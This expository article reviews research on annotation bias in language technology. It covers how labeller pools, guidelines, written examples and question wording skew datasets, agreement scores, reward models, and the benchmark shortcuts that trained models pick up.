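# Annotation bias in language technology: how labellers, guidelines and labelling procedures shape trained models

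## How text is labelled, and how a skew differs from noise

Annotation bias is a systematic distortion in the labels from which a language system learns. Toxicity filters, sentiment classifiers and chatbots all depend on labellers, people who read text and record judgements about it. Anything that pushes those judgements in one direction can affect the finished system. Most research papers call labellers annotators, and a language model can also do their work. Labellers follow a guideline, which is the set of written definitions, instructions and examples they receive. They record their judgements through an annotation instrument, which is the set of screens, questions, answer options and ordering used to present the task.

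Annotation takes three forms, which Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) call labelling, production and evaluation in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Labelling in this narrow sense means sorting existing text into categories, such as toxic or harmless. Production means writing new text to order, such as a sentence that contradicts another. Evaluation means judging quality, against a rubric or by simple preference. In chatbot development, it often means reading two answers to the same question and marking the better one.

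### One project from start to finish

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, set out to build a classifier to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. They took a list of words and phrases from Hatebase.org, a website that compiles terms internet users consider hateful, and searched Twitter for tweets containing them. They then downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users who had posted them, which gave 85.4 million tweets, and drew a random sample of about 25,000 that contained a listed term.

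Davidson and colleagues next wrote a guideline defining hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or aims to degrade, humiliate or insult its members. They added a paragraph explaining the definition and warned labellers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. Other teams define hate speech differently. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) point out in *Confronting Abusive Language Online* that some messages labelled as hate speech in an earlier dataset would not qualify under Davidson and colleagues' definition.

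The labellers were workers on CrowdFlower, an online platform that paid people for small tasks. Smaller projects often recruit more selectively. For *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), the researchers trained three native speakers each of Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, gave them three one-sentence definitions and ran a pilot on 100 tweets in each language. All ten researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed called the choice of labellers a key decision, and seven said that limits such as cost and time kept them from using experts regularly.

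At least three CrowdFlower workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The platform reported 92% agreement, which served as the quality check. Davidson and colleagues kept each tweet's majority label and dropped tweets without one, which left 24,802. Of these, 5% were labelled hate speech and 76% offensive.

The team then turned each tweet into numerical features (short word sequences, parts of speech, sentiment, readability) and trained a logistic regression, a simple model that weights the features and outputs a probability for each category. To test it, they held back some labelled tweets and compared the model's predictions with the labels. Overall precision was 0.91 and recall was 0.90, but the model did much worse on hate speech. Only 44% of the tweets it classified as hateful had that label, and it identified 61% of the tweets that did.

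Davidson and colleagues then read the errors. Some labellers seemed to have picked out words without considering the context. More consistently, labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic slurs as hateful and sexist ones as merely offensive. The 92% agreement did not reveal this pattern because the labellers largely shared the habit.

Readers would struggle to reconstruct most published labelling projects in this detail. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract information on 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 computational linguistics papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how labellers were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but released the guideline for 34.1% and described any training of the labellers for 18.7%.

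### Noise and skew

Labels that a researcher would dispute can add either noise or a skew to a dataset. Noise is random error, as when a labeller skims a tweet or is tired and clicks the wrong button, and could as easily err the other way on the next item. A skew is a systematic shift of labels in one direction, which can happen when labellers hold a settled view about sexist insults.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express this with a model borrowed from psychology and survey research:

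observed label = true value + item difficulty + labeller's tendency + passing noise

Item difficulty affects everybody who reads an ambiguous sentence. A labeller's tendency is stable. Someone without medical knowledge may reject the claim that vitamin D deficiency raises the risk of fractures, and reject it again a month later. Passing noise is what makes the same person answer correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. (The sum describes an underlying scale, which the model then converts into the probability of a correct label.)

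Chew and colleagues tested whether the parts could be separated in practice by analysing 500 sentence pairs that four labellers had judged in two rounds, two months apart. They counted every departure from the consensus as an error. Most of the variation they could attribute came from differences between items, which had a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for differences between labellers and 0.22 for differences between rounds. The errors were therefore not purely random, although four labellers are too few to say much about people in general.

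Some disagreement between labellers reflects real differences of judgement rather than error, and researchers call this label variation. One person may find "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time, while another never does. Chew and colleagues handle such cases by letting the true value differ from person to person. Label variation can skew a dataset heavily in one direction even when no labeller has made a mistake. More careful work would not remove consistent disagreement among informed, well-intentioned labellers, which Gautam and Srinath (2024), in *Blind Spots and Biases*, consider more worrying than laziness or distraction.

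Noise in the average label shrinks as data grow because independent errors fall on both sides of the correct value and tend to cancel. Labellers' stable tendencies can also cancel if the pool contains opposite ones in the right proportions. If the tendencies lean the same way, collecting more labels from the same pool does not remove the skew, and the average converges on the wrong value.

### The weighted pool

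A small formula makes this exact. Suppose the labellers fall into two groups, A and B. For a fixed guideline and instrument, the chance that a given item receives a label is the average of the groups' chances, weighted by each group's share of the pool:

P(label) = share of A × chance in A + share of B × chance in B

Suppose members of group A flag a certain phrase as toxic 80% of the time and members of group B flag it 10% of the time. A pool that is 75% A and 25% B will flag it 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 62.5% of the time. If the proportions are reversed, the pool will flag it 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 27.5% of the time. A majority vote would most likely mark the phrase as toxic in the first case and harmless in the second, even though each group's opinion of it is the same in both.

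Now suppose the public the system will serve is half A and half B, so the target is 45%. With 100 labels from the first pool, the observed share will typically land within about 5 percentage points of 62.5%. With 10,000 labels, it will typically land within about half a point. The extra labels reduce the noise but leave the 17.5-point gap between 62.5% and 45% unchanged.

The condition about a fixed guideline and instrument is needed because rewording a question can change the 80% for one group, the 10% for the other, or both. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites a classic example from survey research, in which people answer differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them.

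Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied the same arithmetic to a trained classifier. Using 3,000 tweets that many people had labelled, they simulated two types of labeller, one less and one more inclined than the original labellers to call a tweet offensive. The target population was half of each. They then trained RoBERTa, a widely used language model, on labels from a balanced pool and from pools in which the less inclined type supplied two thirds or three quarters of the labels. With the balanced pool, the model's predicted probabilities stayed about equally close to the true share of people who would call a tweet offensive, however far apart the two types were. With the unbalanced pools, the predictions moved further from the true share as the types diverged. For hate speech, a much rarer label, the results on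 the full set of tweets were unstable and showed no such pattern. Because the labeller types were simulated, the experiment shows how an unbalanced pool can skew a model's predictions, but not how large the effect is among real people.

### From rankings to a reward model

The pool matters in the same way when labellers rank chatbot answers. Each judgement yields a preference label, which records which of two answers a labeller thought better. Developers use many thousands of these labels to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) built one from an existing language model by adding a layer that converts the model's internal representation of the finished answer into a score. The usual training objective, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), comes from the Bradley–Terry model of choice,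 in which the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers in place of the labellers, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Developers can also use the scores to select the best of several answers.

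Only the difference between two answers' scores matters, and the mix of labellers in the pool determines that difference. Suppose group A prefers the first of two answers 80% of the time and group B prefers it 10% of the time. A reward model fitted to this pair alone scores the first answer about 0.5 points higher than the second if the pool is 75% A, but almost a full point lower if the pool is 25% A. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooling comparisons from varied labellers does not recover a neutral "human preference". Preference labels are also judgements made under instructions and time pressure, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

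### Why test data can hide a skew

Developers normally test a classifier on part of the labelled data that they set aside from training. If the training labels are skewed, the test labels are skewed in the same way. If a classifier learns from the pool that is 75% A to flag the phrase in the example, the test labels will also flag it, and the classifier will be marked correct even though most of the public would disagree.

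The size of the effect is hard to measure on real data, because nobody has the correct labels to compare with. Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta therefore used simulated data in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human labellers, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then tested the network on the remaining 1,000, against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

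When the corruption was random, the network scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. It had not learned the noise, and some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the test data. When the simulated labeller overused one of the five labels, the network learned to overuse it too. If the overuse was strong, the network scored higher against the corrupted labels than against the true ones. Changing the size of the dataset did not markedly change the result.

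The choice of metric can also hide a skew. In Eckman and colleagues' simulation, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall for yes-or-no decisions, barely differed between the balanced and unbalanced pools, even though the predicted probabilities for offensive language became inaccurate.

### What agreement scores measure

Most projects rely on agreement between labellers as their main evidence of quality. The plain percentage is misleading when one answer dominates, since two people who call nearly everything harmless will agree nearly all the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. In the form given by Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, it is

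α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Imagine two labellers who read 100 comments, agree that 92 are harmless and 2 are toxic, and split on the other 6. They agree 94% of the time. But of their 200 labels only 10 say "toxic", so two labels drawn at random would differ only about 9.5% of the time. Alpha is 1 − 0.06 / 0.095, or roughly 0.37.

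By a common rule of thumb, data with an agreement score of 0.8 or more are fit for use, and 0.67 to 0.8 is tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta found no safe threshold. They used Cohen's kappa, which is closely related to alpha, and report that alpha gives similar results. When the features predicted the true label very strongly, overusing one label inflated test scores only once agreement fell below about 0.55. When the features were weak predictors, it could inflate test scores even with agreement above 0.8.

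High agreement shows that labels are repeatable, but it doesn't rule out a skew, because a skew is repeatable too. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) compares this to measuring height with bathroom scales. The readings will match closely, but they will be readings of weight. Labellers can likewise agree because they share a false assumption or misread an unclear instruction in the same way.

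Judged by how often labellers agree, a uniform pool can even look better than a representative one. Suppose two labellers are drawn at random from a large pool to judge the phrase that group A flags 80% of the time and group B 10%. If the pool is half A and half B, they agree about half the time. If it consists only of group B, they agree 82% of the time. A manager who chose the pool with higher agreement would pick the second, and the share of "toxic" labels would fall from 45% to 10%.

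Trying to raise agreement can also change what a project measures. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed was coding trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, and widened the unit from the sentence to the whole exchange because that raised agreement. A remark made three times in an exchange then counted once, although the researcher acknowledged that repetition adds to a remark's effect on listeners. Low agreement also needs interpretation, since it may reflect noise, a vague guideline or genuine label variation. Artstein's chapter on agreement studies recommends using them to explore patterns in the data, not merely to accept or reject a labelling scheme.

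### Bias from labels, texts and pretraining

"Bias" has two senses in this literature, and annotation bias covers both. In the statistical sense, any skew is a bias, whether or not it hurts anyone. For example, a labeller creates a skew by habitually marking "Yeah" as agreement when the speaker only meant "I'm listening". The other sense concerns harm to social groups. If labellers more often mark African American English (AAE), a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, as toxic, a classifier trained on their labels will have a higher false positive rate for AAE speakers, so it will wrongly flag a larger share of their harmless posts.

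Labels are only one source of bias in a model. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, distinguish bias in the labels from bias in the choice of texts, bias in the pretrained representations on which a model builds, and the tendency of training to enlarge differences already in the data. Their standard example of bias in the choice of texts is a set of grammar tools trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles. The tools work best on the language of middle-aged white men, who wrote most of the articles, and flawless labelling would not have fixed this. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues sampled tweets using a list of hateful terms, so their classifier often missed hateful messages that contained no slur.

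Pretraining is the earlier stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of mostly unlabelled text. To isolate its effect, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, gave copies of RoBERTa extra pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning news and Reddit posts, then trained every copy on the same hate speech labels. Overall performance stayed similar, but the copies differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular identity groups. An uneven error rate alone therefore doesn't show that the labellers caused it. To attribute it to them, a researcher has to change the labels while holding the texts and the pretrained model fixed.

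## When labellers write the examples: patterns from instructions and personal habits

The workers in Davidson and colleagues' project judged tweets that already existed. In many other projects, labellers are given a label first and then write text to fit it, such as a sentence that has to be false. Their wording can skew the data even when every label is correct.

Researchers have studied this most closely in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis must be true), contradiction (it must be false) or neutral (it could be either). The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015, contains about 550,000 such pairs. Its makers showed crowd workers captions of Flickr photographs and asked them to write three new sentences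 about each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

In a worked example, the guideline paired the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" with "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as neutral and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a contradiction. A later corpus, MultiNLI, used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources.

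### Guessing the label from half of the pair

A quick way to contradict a caption is to deny it. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) gives the example of turning "A boy in a large pool" into "Nobody is in a pool". In the paper's data, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labelled a contradiction.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several of the workers' other habits. "Sleeping" is common in contradictions because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph. Cats are also common, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. To write a neutral hypothesis, which is possible but not certain, workers added an adjective such as "sad" or a reason for what was happening. To write an entailment, which must be true,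 they made the caption vaguer, replacing "guitar" with "instrument", or deleted words. The length of a hypothesis is therefore also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of entailments have seven or fewer.

These are annotation artifacts, surface patterns that come from how the data was collected and let a model predict the label without solving the task. The standard test for them is to hide the premise. Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most frequent label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

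In the same year Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the test with a neural network on ten datasets. The network beat the most frequent label on six of them. A selection of their results shows how much depended on where the hypotheses came from:

| Dataset | Origin of the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Most frequent label |
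|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SciTail | Converted exam questions, which workers judged | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| SICK | Sentences edited by rule, which workers judged | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | Generated by rule from earlier labels | 86.6% | 65.4% |

The gains relative to the baseline were largest where people had written the hypotheses. On three of the five datasets in which people only judged ready-made pairs, the network learned nothing useful and predicted the most frequent label. The SPR result shows that automatic generation can also leave strong patterns.

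Poliak and colleagues looked for "give-away" words by calculating, for each word, the share of its occurrences that carry a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word with that label) / count(word)

In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) applied the formula to about a third of SNLI. "Nobody" occurred 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, and "sleeping" occurred 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. No single word accounts for much of the corpus, however, and the classifier's accuracy comes from many small habits added together. The five words that Gururangan and colleagues found most indicative of contradiction in SNLI each occur in 0.1% to 3.2% of the contradictions.

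The individual examples can still be correct, as "Nobody is in a pool" does contradict the caption. The skew comes from which contradictions the workers happened to think of, so it is hard to remove afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word will remain mainly in neutral and entailed sentences and become a clue to those labels instead.

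They also tested how far the leading models of the time depended on artifacts. They divided the test items into easy ones, which fastText had got right from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that saw both premise and hypothesis scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts. The gap supports this, but a model that relied only on fastText's clues would have failed nearly all the hard items, so the three models must also have been using the premise. In a 2022 study cited by Proebsting and Poliak, Srikanth and Rudinger likewise found that models can do well without the premise but still use it when they have it.

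Translation does not fully remove the clues. *AmericasNLI* (2021) extended this kind of inference data to Indigenous languages of the Americas, and its best hypothesis-only model still reached 44.2% accuracy, where chance is about 33%.

### Patterns copied from the guideline

Several of SNLI's artifacts already appear in the guideline's example about the dogs. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the strongest signs of entailment in the corpus, and "to catch a stick" states a purpose, as many neutral hypotheses do. Gururangan and colleagues thought the example had probably primed the workers. One guideline isn't enough evidence to confirm this, since workers given captions about dogs in fields would often have written about animals outdoors anyway.

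In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks, most of them collections of questions written by crowd workers. They proposed that labellers pick up patterns from a guideline's examples and reproduce them in the data they write, an effect the paper calls instruction bias. For each guideline, they searched the examples by hand for recurring sequences of at least two words, merged near-equivalents and took the most frequent as the dominant pattern. They then counted how often that pattern appeared in the collected data.

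On average, a guideline's dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of its examples, 59% of the training items and 62% of the test items. Quoref is a benchmark that tests whether a reader can keep track of whom or what a passage refers to. Four of its guideline's 11 examples were variants of "What is the name", as were 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. In MC-TACO, a test of common sense about time, all three guideline examples for questions about duration used "how long", as did 87.6% of the workers' questions.

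In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the training data than in the guideline. Four of those five guidelines had ten or more examples, so a longer list of examples did not by itself prevent this.

These counts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because the dominant pattern in six of the datasets is "what" or "which" followed by an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "did", and English speakers would ask many questions that way without any guideline. Parmar and colleagues reply that most tasks allow far more variety than the workers produced. For example, a question about duration could begin "For how much time". They also note that datasets for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each resembling its own guideline.

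Their most direct evidence is a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote five questions for each of two tasks, using the MC-TACO and Quoref guidelines with and without the examples. When the students saw examples, 68% of their duration questions for MC-TACO used "how long", compared with 38% when they did not. For Quoref, the share of questions using "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. The questions written without examples were also more varied, with 10 and 9 distinct patterns for the two tasks instead of 4 and 5. The examples therefore seem to have added 30 percentage points in one task and 24 in the other, though ten students are a small group and may not write as crowd workers do. Some of the repetition also comes from the task itself, since 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples.

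### What a copied pattern does to a model

To see whether instruction bias affects models, Parmar and colleagues divided seven of the datasets into items with the dominant pattern and items without it. They trained models on the pattern items only, then on everything, and tested them on both kinds of item. Their main results are for T5, a general-purpose language model that comes in a base size of 220 million parameters and a large size of 770 million. The scores are average F1:

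| Training items | Model size | Pattern test items | Non-pattern test items | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern only | Base | 55.9 | 42.2 | 24.5% |
| Pattern only | Large | 54.5 | 50.0 | 8.3% |
| All | Base | 56.4 | 52.4 | 7.1% |
| All | Large | 54.8 | 53.4 | 2.6% |

The drops are relative, so the first is a fall of 13.7 points, or 24.5% of 55.9.

The base and large averages do not cover the same datasets. For DROP, whose questions require arithmetic, Parmar and colleagues used one specialised model and counted it with the base models. After training only on "How many field goals" questions, it scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Without DROP, the base models' average drop after pattern-only training is about 16%, still twice the large models' drop. The benefit of size also varied by model. For BART, another language model, the drops after pattern-only training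 were 27.9% for the base size and 22.2% for the large one, but after training on everything they were almost identical, at 10.5% and 10.4%.

A model may score lower on non-pattern items because they are harder, rather than because it has learned the pattern in place of the task. Parmar and colleagues did not measure difficulty separately. But when they added the non-pattern training items, the base models' average rose by about 10 points on non-pattern test items and by only half a point on pattern items. Much of the original gap must therefore have come from a lack of training on non-pattern items, although DROP alone accounts for about two thirds of the rise. Difficulty could explain all of the smaller gaps that remained after training on both kinds of item.

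It is also unclear how much the benchmark scores overstate the models' abilities. That depends on how often the pattern occurs in questions people ask for their own purposes, and Parmar and colleagues knew of no collection of complex natural questions for comparison.

### Writers whom a model can recognise

All the workers on a project read the same guideline, but each has a personal way of writing. These personal habits matter because a few people often write most of a dataset. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice questions, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, the second of which covers science. In the versions used in the study, 380 workers had written about 400,000 items for MultiNLI, 132 had written 11,096 for CommonsenseQA, and 84 had written 5,457 for OpenBookQA. One person had written 24% of OpenBookQA.

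Geva and colleagues first added the writer's identifier to each item and trained BERT, then a widely used language model, on the result. Accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that difference could easily be due to chance. An identifier contains no information about science or logic, so it can help only if the writers' habits are related to the correct answers.

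A model in ordinary use isn't given the writer's identity, but it may be able to infer it from the text. Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers in each dataset this way. It did very well on CommonsenseQA, with F1 scores between 0.76 and 0.91. It scored 0.80 for the most prolific writer in OpenBookQA, but below 0.5 for all five in MultiNLI.

In the third experiment, Geva and colleagues tested BERT on items by people who had written none of the training data. A random division of a dataset puts items by the same person in both the training and the test data, so a model can benefit from having learned that person's habits. The experiment compared BERT's accuracy on the new writers' items with its accuracy on a random division of the same size, using five groups of five less prolific writers for each dataset. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for every group,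 by between 12 and 23 percentage points, though the test sets were small (roughly 45 to 130 questions) and the results varied considerably between runs. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for about half of the groups, by up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MultiNLI.

Some people may write harder questions, and Geva and colleagues checked for this in a way that Parmar and colleagues did not. They took one prolific writer's items as the test set and moved 10%, 20% or 30% of them into the training set, removing other items to keep the training set the same size. If the writer's questions were merely harder, a few more examples should have made little difference. On CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for each of the five most prolific writers. On MultiNLI it hardly changed, which suggests that difficulty explains most of the variation there.

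Geva and colleagues recommend testing models on examples from new writers during data collection, and having different people write the training and test data. This separation exposes personal habits, but it would not expose instruction bias if both groups worked from the same guideline.

Reading a few items is unlikely to reveal a personal habit either. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, analysed explanations that four labellers had written for their decisions on the same 500 sentence pairs. One labeller tended to write longer explanations, for example, and another used the first person more often. A classifier identified the writer of a single explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time when given the average of 50 explanations by the same person.

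### Current models and hidden questions

BERT and T5 are small and old by present standards. Developers often test current models with multiple-choice questions, for which somebody has to write both the correct and the wrong answers. Showing a model only the answer options, without the question, is equivalent to hiding the premise.

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to choose the correct answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 39% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options. The options contained stronger clues to the answer where a language model had helped to write them. On MMLU-Pro, which used GPT-4 Turbo to increase the number of options from four to ten, the model got 41%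 right, where chance is 10%.

Such training shows that clues exist, but not that a model would find them without it. Untrained, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Whether a model has been trained this way also matters when researchers check a new dataset. *SEA-NLI* (2026), an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two models given only the hypothesis scored between 21% and 29%, below the 33.3% expected by chance. It concludes that the data are robust against simple artifacts. If the models were merely prompted, this is a lenient test, because they could not learn patterns specific to the dataset.

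Larger models do better without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 recent models only the answer options from three benchmarks. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes used a superficial clue. When the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. It failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

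Often, though, the models tried to work out the missing question. On ARC, the reconstructed question matched the real one 83% of the time when the model's answer was correct, and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Reconstructing a question takes knowledge of the subject, unlike reacting to the word "nobody". The evidence is indirect, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

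A follow-up by Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), *BenchMarker*, applied this distinction to 12 benchmarks. It counted an item as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options alone and had not reconstructed the question. Models could answer 83% of TruthfulQA items from the options alone, but only 6% had a shortcut by this definition. Shortcuts were more common in SocialIQA, a set of crowd-written questions about social situations, where more than a fifth of the items had one. Removing such items from all 12 benchmarks did not change the ranking of ten current models. For comparing models, at least, these shortcuts seem to matter less than the high scores on hidden questions imply.

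*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing them the question with and without answer options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than when they had to produce an answer freely, which the study attributes to information in the options. Some uses of that information are legitimate, such as checking each option against a calculation, so the advantage does not measure artifacts alone.

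### When models write the examples or learn from them

Replacing the workers with language models does not remove the artifacts. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions given to SNLI's workers, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. BERT predicted the label correctly for 86% to 96% of the machine-written items, compared with 72% for SNLI. A simpler classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's data but barely beat guessing on SNLI.

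The models also copied from the guideline's examples. SNLI's example of an entailment begins with "There", and 99% of the occurrences of "There" in Mistral's hypotheses were in entailments. The models also reused phrases. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 hypotheses, usually to contradict a caption. The set-up probably encouraged this repetition, because the models answered each request separately and so could not follow the advice to workers against reusing a sentence. The machine-written hypotheses still contained stereotypes, linking women with baking and shopping, and men with suits and football.

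A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on the workers' own. GPT-4 had apparently produced many of the same artifacts in a more concentrated form. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the two sets, so GPT-4 probably didn't simply copy from SNLI. However, they used a single prompt and models from 2023, and did not filter the output as careful developers would.

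Artifacts can also reach chatbots through instruction tuning, in which a model learns to follow requests from examples of requests and good answers. Developers often make these examples by inserting items from older labelled datasets into a fixed set of request templates. One such collection, FlanV2, includes items from a version of SNLI with added explanations. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) investigated whether models learn to associate a template's grammatical form with a particular kind of task.

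In an initial controlled experiment, the researchers trained OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements in which each type of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model completed 94% of the facts correctly when tested with the usual pattern, but only 40% with a pattern belonging to another type of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, the model still gave the original answer 93% of the time. It had learned to respond to the form of the sentence more than to its meaning. By design, each type of fact always had the same pattern in training, which is a stronger link than in real data.

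For a more realistic case, Shaib and colleagues tested OLMo-2-7B on a sentiment task from FlanV2, which had been part of its training data. They sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording, then replaced some words with synonyms. Accuracy was 85% with the templates it had handled correctly and 48% with the others. Some of this gap follows from the sorting, since the model had already failed with the second group. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, with 69% and 36%, but Shaib and colleagues call its connection to FlanV2 speculative because they couldn't confirm that OpenAI had trained it on that collection. They did not test reasoning models. They also studied only templates written by dataset builders, so they did not test whether crowd workers' own habits, such as contradicting a caption with "nobody", carry over into chatbots.

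## How the question is put: definitions, answer options and order

A guideline can skew labels even when labellers only judge existing text. Their answers depend on how the project defines its categories, which answers it offers and the order of its questions. To measure these effects, researchers randomly assign labellers to groups, give every group the same texts and vary part of the guideline or the labelling screen between groups.

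### Asking for an opinion or for a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under a descriptive guideline, labellers are free to give their own views, so the labels form a kind of opinion survey. Under a prescriptive guideline, they must set their views aside and apply the project's written rule. A researcher studying how people's ideas of hate speech differ needs descriptive labels, while a social media company needs prescriptive ones because its classifier has to enforce company policy.

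To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's platform for small paid tasks, and randomly divided them into three groups. Everyone judged the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset, each of which had split the original labellers two to one. The opinion group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The other two groups answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" One of these groups had a link to a detailed guideline and an instruction to disregard personal feelings. The other had only a short definition of hate speech as abusive content that targets a protected group or its members.

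| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The people with the short definition agreed with each other no more than those giving their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Labellers who get only a brief definition therefore seem to rely on their own views. Most of the higher agreement probably came from the detailed guideline, although the instruction to disregard personal feelings may have helped. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary tweets, because the tweets in the study had already divided one set of labellers.

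Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse and found two that did not clearly follow either approach. One was Davidson and colleagues' dataset, partly because its definition depends on what a tweet's author intended. Röttger and colleagues consider such datasets the least useful, because the labels neither record a range of opinions in an interpretable way nor follow one rule consistently.

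Both approaches have drawbacks. Descriptive labels represent a population only if dozens or even hundreds of its members judge each text. One study that Röttger and colleagues cite collected labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual label is a sincere opinion or a mistake. A majority vote discards the differences that descriptive labelling is meant to record.

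With a prescriptive guideline, disagreement means somebody has misapplied the rule or the rule has a gap, and the project can correct either. Outsiders can also read the rule and object to it. But someone has to choose the rule, and any skew in it will affect every label. Rules also need to be long to cover most cases. In 2021, a whistleblower shared guidelines for Facebook's moderators that ran to 300 pages.

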